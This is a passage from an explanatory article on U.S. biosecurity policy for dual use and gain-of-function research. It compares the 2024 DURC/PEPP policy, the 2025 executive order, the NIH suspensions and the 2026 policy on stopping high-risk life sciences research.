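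The other two agents had no such second route into Category 1. Risk Groups rank danger to people, so a plant pathogen does not have one, and *Peronosclerospora* dropped out of the category. African horse sickness virus should have dropped out as well, because the policy's clause on unranked agents covers only those "affecting humans," and APHIS described the disease as one that does not pass to people. APHIS removed the virus from the select agent list because it depends on insects to spread, which would make it hard to use as a weapon. NDSU cautiously kept the virus on its own list, under the heading of agents that the biosafety manual assigns to level 3 or 4, though the policy's wording did not require this.

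Other universities had not yet updated their lists. Texas A&M's appendix, from March 2025, still numbered the select agents up to 68. In April, UConn's *DURC PEPP Agent Toxin Checklist* (2025) still included both African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora*. An outdated list leads at worst to an unnecessary review if an agent has been removed, but it could allow a study to proceed without review if one has been added.

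The rules also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. This made no difference to Category 1, which treats all select agents alike.

### Category 2 has no agent list

Category 2 is based on what a pathogen can do. The 2024 policy defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that is likely capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is one that results from experiments that increase a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence, or ability to escape existing immunity enough that it may pose a significant threat. The government changed the term from the 2017 framework's "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" to make clear that research could qualify even if the starting pathogen had no pandemic potential.

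To fall in Category 2, research must involve or be expected to produce a pathogen with pandemic potential. It must also be expected to enhance transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or to create, use or transfer an extinct pandemic pathogen or an existing PEPP. Reviewers must also judge that the resulting pathogen may pose a significant threat. Smallpox virus and 1918 influenza virus count as extinct or eradicated pathogens even if nobody intends to enhance them. The guidance adds the H2N2 influenza virus that circulated from 1957 to 1968, which the policy's footnote does not mention.

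Under this approach, a pathogen's status can change with circumstances. The guidance treats the original SARS-CoV-2 as a pathogen with pandemic potential in early 2020, when people had no immunity and no vaccine existed. By May 2024 it no longer qualified, although an enhanced version still could. Natural Ebola virus doesn't qualify either, because it spreads mainly through direct contact with body fluids and no outbreak has become a pandemic, but a version altered to spread more easily might. Seasonal influenza is not on the Category 1 list, but research on it can still come under review. In one of the guidance's examples, a project meant to produce a weakened vaccine strain might instead produce one that evades the immune system, so the scientist refers it for a Category 2 assessment.

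The first step is no longer easy, because a scientist has to estimate whether a modified virus could spread uncontrollably. The guidance gives some benchmarks, such as whether each case leads to more than one further case on average, but states that these figures vary with conditions and may not exist for many laboratory pathogens. It also lists work that typically falls outside Category 2, including disease surveillance and most vaccine development.

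Research that meets both definitions counts as Category 2, and reviewers should still address its dual use risks. It goes to a federal department-level panel, not just the funding agency, and the scientist must report progress twice a year instead of once. For computational research, including work with AI, the government offered only voluntary guidance. It encourages institutions to assess models that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a novel agent or toxin.

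The guidance uses a plague example to show how the two categories apply. A team proposes a study of *Yersinia pestis* that could make the bacterium spread more readily among rodents. Plague once caused pandemics, so the team considers Category 2 first. The guidance rules it out on the grounds that modern medicine and public health would stop both the natural and the modified bacterium from spreading uncontrollably. That seems reasonable for this study, though it would be less convincing for one that made the bacterium resistant to those medicines. The rodent study does meet the first two conditions for Category 1, since *Y. pestis* is a select agent and greater transmissibility is a listed outcome. The IRE would then decide whether the study is DURC. If it is, the plan might call for extra safety measures or a weakened strain.

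### The added workload

Universities expected far more reviews. Kristin West of COGR, an association of research universities, and Sherry Bohn, president of the biosafety association ABSA International, told research administrators that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). They predicted a substantial increase in the projects that committees would have to screen. They singled out laboratories with small amounts of toxins, many of which would face a dual use review for the first time.

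NIH, which funds most of the affected research, published its plan on January 10, 2025. The plan applied the policy to both new and existing grants, and assessments of current projects were due with their next progress reports. Ten days later, the new administration told agencies to consider postponing pending rules. West and Bohn could not say whether this covered NIH's plan, but they advised universities to prepare for May 6 regardless.

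Like the 2014 policy, the 2024 policy directed agencies to require review of privately funded work wherever they had the authority. NIH, the largest funder, made this review optional and only "strongly encourages" it, although the number of select agents alone on the list had more than quadrupled.

The government defended the longer list partly on practical grounds. According to the guidance, officials wanted a risk-based approach that researchers would already recognize, so they used the NIH Risk Groups. Many laboratories consult those rankings when they plan their safety measures. The design also limits the work each listed agent creates, because a project that could not lead to any of the nine outcomes needs no DURC assessment. But someone must first establish that for every project with a listed agent. West and Bohn recommended that universities survey their scientists to find out who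 used the agents in Appendix C and what the reviews would cost. Many institutions evidently still did not know this weeks before the policy was due to take effect.

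## The 2025 order and the 2026 policy that dropped agent lists

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. He also directed it to write guidance for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement was ready. He ordered an immediate end to federal funding for such research in China, other countries of concern, and countries without adequate oversight.

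Scientists use "gain of function" loosely for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. The order defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in two parts that are not fully consistent. The first describes research on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its pathogenicity (capacity to cause disease) or transmissibility. The second limits coverage to work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes.

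Those outcomes closely follow the seven in the 2012 policy. They include drug resistance and evasion of diagnostic tests, neither of which necessarily makes an agent more harmful or transmissible. It is unclear whether a study that could produce only drug resistance counts as DGOF research. The order has no agent list, so the question could arise for any pathogen.

### Which rules applied until July 2026

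OSTP missed its 120-day deadline of September 2, 2025, by more than ten months. In the meantime, the select agent regulations applied as before, and the funder of the work determined which research policy covered it.

NIH acted first, and on May 7 it withdrew its January plan for carrying out the 2024 policy. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) said that the order's definitions now took precedence and that the agency would accept no new applications for DGOF research.

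The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that no other agency had issued a notice by May 9. Trump had ordered OSTP to replace the 2024 policy but had not revoked it, and universities drew different conclusions about whether to keep following it. Harvard Medical School told its researchers that the order superseded the policy's implementation. The University of California advised its campuses to keep following its own version of the policy for any funder that had not rescinded it, according to the newsletter item *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*. By July, USDA had joined NIH in requiring reports of DGOF research, according to COGR (2025).

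This left it unclear at NIH what federal review a project with a select agent needed if it raised dual use concerns but did not meet the order's definition. NIH's notice did not mention the 2012 and 2014 policies.

### The suspended projects

On June 18, NIH announced in its second *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate support for DGOF research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. Institutions had until June 30 to search their awards for projects that NIH had missed. The order allowed agencies to make exceptions to a suspension if they reported them to OSTP, but NIH said it would not accept requests for exceptions.

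By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which cited reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. The group, which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, itself counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. *Science* had also obtained a letter to the White House in which NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

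About half of the first suspensions involved the tuberculosis bacterium, which is not a select agent and which the 2024 policy had exempted from Category 1. Twelve of the 22 tuberculosis awards fell under the outcome that covers resistance and evasion of detection. Treatment Action Group objected that most of the studies were looking for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and that others were trying to weaken it.

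NIH staff and their leadership disagreed about what the definition covered. According to the group's account, the *Washington Post* reported that Memoli had overridden agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe. NIH said in a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that agency leaders had asked its infectious disease institute for every project that could fall under the definition. According to the post, staff "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which projects actually did, and Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

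On either account, NIH paused projects that its own specialists did not regard as DGOF research. Briefly pausing many projects is defensible if someone reviews them quickly. But the June notice referred only to projects "meeting the definition," and the independent body that would eventually review doubtful cases did not yet exist. In a letter that July, a group led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that it was alarmed by the suspensions and that the research was already under close scrutiny.

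### The definitions in the 2026 policy

The government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), on July 28, 2026, though it is dated July 20. The policy describes its definitions as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach." *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for the biology federation FASEB, draws the same contrast. That contrast is accurate for DURC, but Category 2 of the 2024 policy already had no agent list. The larger change is that the government now refuses to fund research that meets the policy's definition, whereas earlier policies mostly required review and a plan to reduce the risks.

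The U.S. Government took most of its definition of "biological agent" from the federal criminal law on biological weapons and added toxins of biological origin. The term covers any microorganism, infectious material, or component of either that can cause death, disease or other harm in a living organism. It also covers those that can spoil food, water, equipment or materials, or damage natural resources, so a bacterium that corrodes pipelines would qualify even if it never made anyone ill.

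The seven outcomes are nearly the same as in the 2025 order, but the surrounding wording has changed several times since 2012.

| Point | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2025 order | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Fifteen select agents | Any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease | Any biological agent |
| Link to an outcome | Produces, aims at, or is reasonably likely to produce it | Seeks or achieves it | Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving it |
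| Disrupting immunity | Exempt if clinically or agriculturally justified | No exemption | No exemption |
| Making hosts more susceptible | Any host population | Human hosts | Human, animal or plant hosts |
| Recreating extinct agents | Only those among the fifteen | Any | Any |

The first outcome is enhancing an agent's harmful consequences, and a footnote to it adds the creation of mirror organisms. These hypothetical life forms, built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, could not have been on any list of existing pathogens. The seventh outcome again covers rinderpest, which neither category of the 2024 policy had seemed to cover.

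Because so many agents and outcomes are in scope, the requirement that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences" does much to determine what the policy covers. The policy defines these as substantially negative effects on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on several sectors can count together, and an "information hazard," meaning harm that comes from knowledge, can also count. The policy sets no numerical threshold, and defining "significant" as "substantially negative" gives a reviewer little help with a borderline case.

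This requirement should exclude most routine microbiology. A study that makes a common laboratory bacterium resistant to an antibiotic matches the third outcome, but reviewers would rarely expect it to harm society. Tuberculosis is a less obvious case because a drug-resistant strain could do serious harm, but resistant strains already circulate and one more in a secure laboratory might add little to the danger.

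### Prohibited and potential DGOF research

The policy's second class, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government can fund this research only after an outside review confirms that it is not DGOF research.

A laboratory might want to study how a bird flu virus multiplies in human cells. If the scientists intend to produce a version that is better adapted to people and could cause serious harm, the government will not fund the work. If such a version is only a possible by-product, the project counts as potential DGOF research and goes to review. But if the by-product is likely enough to be a "substantial risk," the project is prohibited.

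The last two cases differ in probability, and the policy does not explain how large a risk must be to count as substantial. It does define "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, much the same threshold as in the 2024 policy. This definition helps separate potential DGOF research from ordinary research but leaves the boundary of the ban unclear.

The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. Its opening section describes some research as unacceptable "in any circumstance," but a footnote to the definition says reviewers should weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. The government says it is not prohibiting the development of essential medical products. Presumably a valuable enough vaccine study could fall outside the definition, but the policy gives no example.

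### Review and penalties

The principal investigator still makes the first decision, and must now state in writing whether each life sciences proposal to a federal agency meets either definition. If a proposal might meet one, the investigator and the university's IRE prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before submitting it. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the investigator and the IRE write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

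Under the earlier policies, such a plan allowed DURC to proceed more safely. The plan must now describe how the scientists will change the experiment so that it involves no DGOF research.

The plan then goes to an independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the funding agency then decides. Agencies can request a 30-day review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security, if the potential benefits exceed the risks. The funding agencies set up the panel and its members include federal officials, so it is independent of the applicant and of any one agency, but not of the government. The panel writes its own charter and review criteria. Infection Control Today (2026) quoted a critic who asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

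The panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which the 2012 policy did not require of agencies. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared free of DGOF concerns. The power to audit is an improvement, because a system that relies on scientists to flag their own work needs a way to find what they miss.

If funded work may have become DGOF research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that commits a violation can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. These penalties can apply even to someone who failed to recognize an unexpected result as DGOF research. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This language comes from the False Claims Act, which lets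 the government sue those who obtain federal money through false statements.

The ban applies only to federal money. An institution with federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its research and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research every year. The government only "strongly" encourages companies with no federal funding to provide similar oversight, and warns that failure to do so may affect their future eligibility for grants and contracts. Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but in July 2026 the government was still assigning an interagency group to explore the options.

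### What remains of the select agent list

The policy does not change the select agent regulations, and the new review panel must include expertise in them. But whether a study needs review no longer depends on the agent being on the list. Making *Yersinia pestis* resistant to a plague drug may still require approval as a restricted experiment, but that approval would not make the work eligible for federal funding.

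The policy also drops the exemptions that came with the lists. It contains no general exclusion for weakened strains or for the Risk Group 3 pathogens that the 2024 policy left out. A researcher can still argue that work with a weakened strain could not harm society, but must do so for the particular experiment.

The policy calls for only one list, of foreign countries, institutions and individuals "of concern." The government will not fund life sciences research in a listed country, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person, whatever the organism. Research in other countries with inadequate oversight needs a separate assessment if it could threaten public health, safety or security.

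Purely computational research, including research involving software that designs new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless an entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent. OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in biology and AI, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* noted that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

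### The arguments over the policy

HHS defended the policy on safety grounds, arguing that taxpayers should never support research that could threaten lives and disrupt communities. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. The policy also turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies" into a single, clear standard, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS preparedness agency.

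The 2026 policy sets a single standard, but not obviously a clear one, because it removes the yes-or-no check of whether an agent is listed and keeps the parts of the test that depend on judgment.

ASM (2026) made a similar complaint the day after the release. It supports strong oversight, but it called the definitions broad and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous. It also warned that bans on "swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw the policy as a step toward holding other countries to American standards. He told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that for research at home he would rather see investment in facilities and training.

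Opinion was already divided over the 2025 order. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for more oversight of research that could start a pandemic, gave it cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts told *Science* that its vague wording could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, saw promise in the order but also a threat to crucial research.

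The tuberculosis suspensions lend some support to the complaint about vagueness, since NIH's staff and leadership could not agree on how to apply the order. The 2026 policy partly addresses the problem by providing a way to review projects whose status is unclear. It does less about the chilling effect. A scientist who is unsure whether an experiment qualifies faces months of review and possibly a five-year funding ban for a mistake, and may choose a different experiment. Those decisions would be hard to count because scientists don't have to report them.

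### The timetable

The review panel was due by October 18, 2026. Guidance from the funding agencies and the list of foreign entities were due by November 17. The policy gives the agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses 120 days.

In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed no guidance for carrying out the new policy. It appears that no such guidance had become public by early December, and neither had the panel members' names or the list of foreign entities. NIH has said that projects it identified as potential DGOF research under the 2025 notices will stay paused until its own requirements are in place. Those it suspended in the summer of 2025 have been paused for well over a year.

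NIH is separately rewriting its biosafety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft published in August, would replace the NIH Guidelines and move the Risk Group classifications into supporting material. The draft is not the missing DGOF guidance, but it would change the other main source of the 2024 agent list.

Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up an IRE, appoint an official contact for DGOF research and establish annual training. One part of the policy requires the IRE and the contact only at institutions whose research has DGOF potential, but the timetable requires them at every institution with federal life sciences funding. Universities would have had 60 days to work from the guidance if it had arrived on time.
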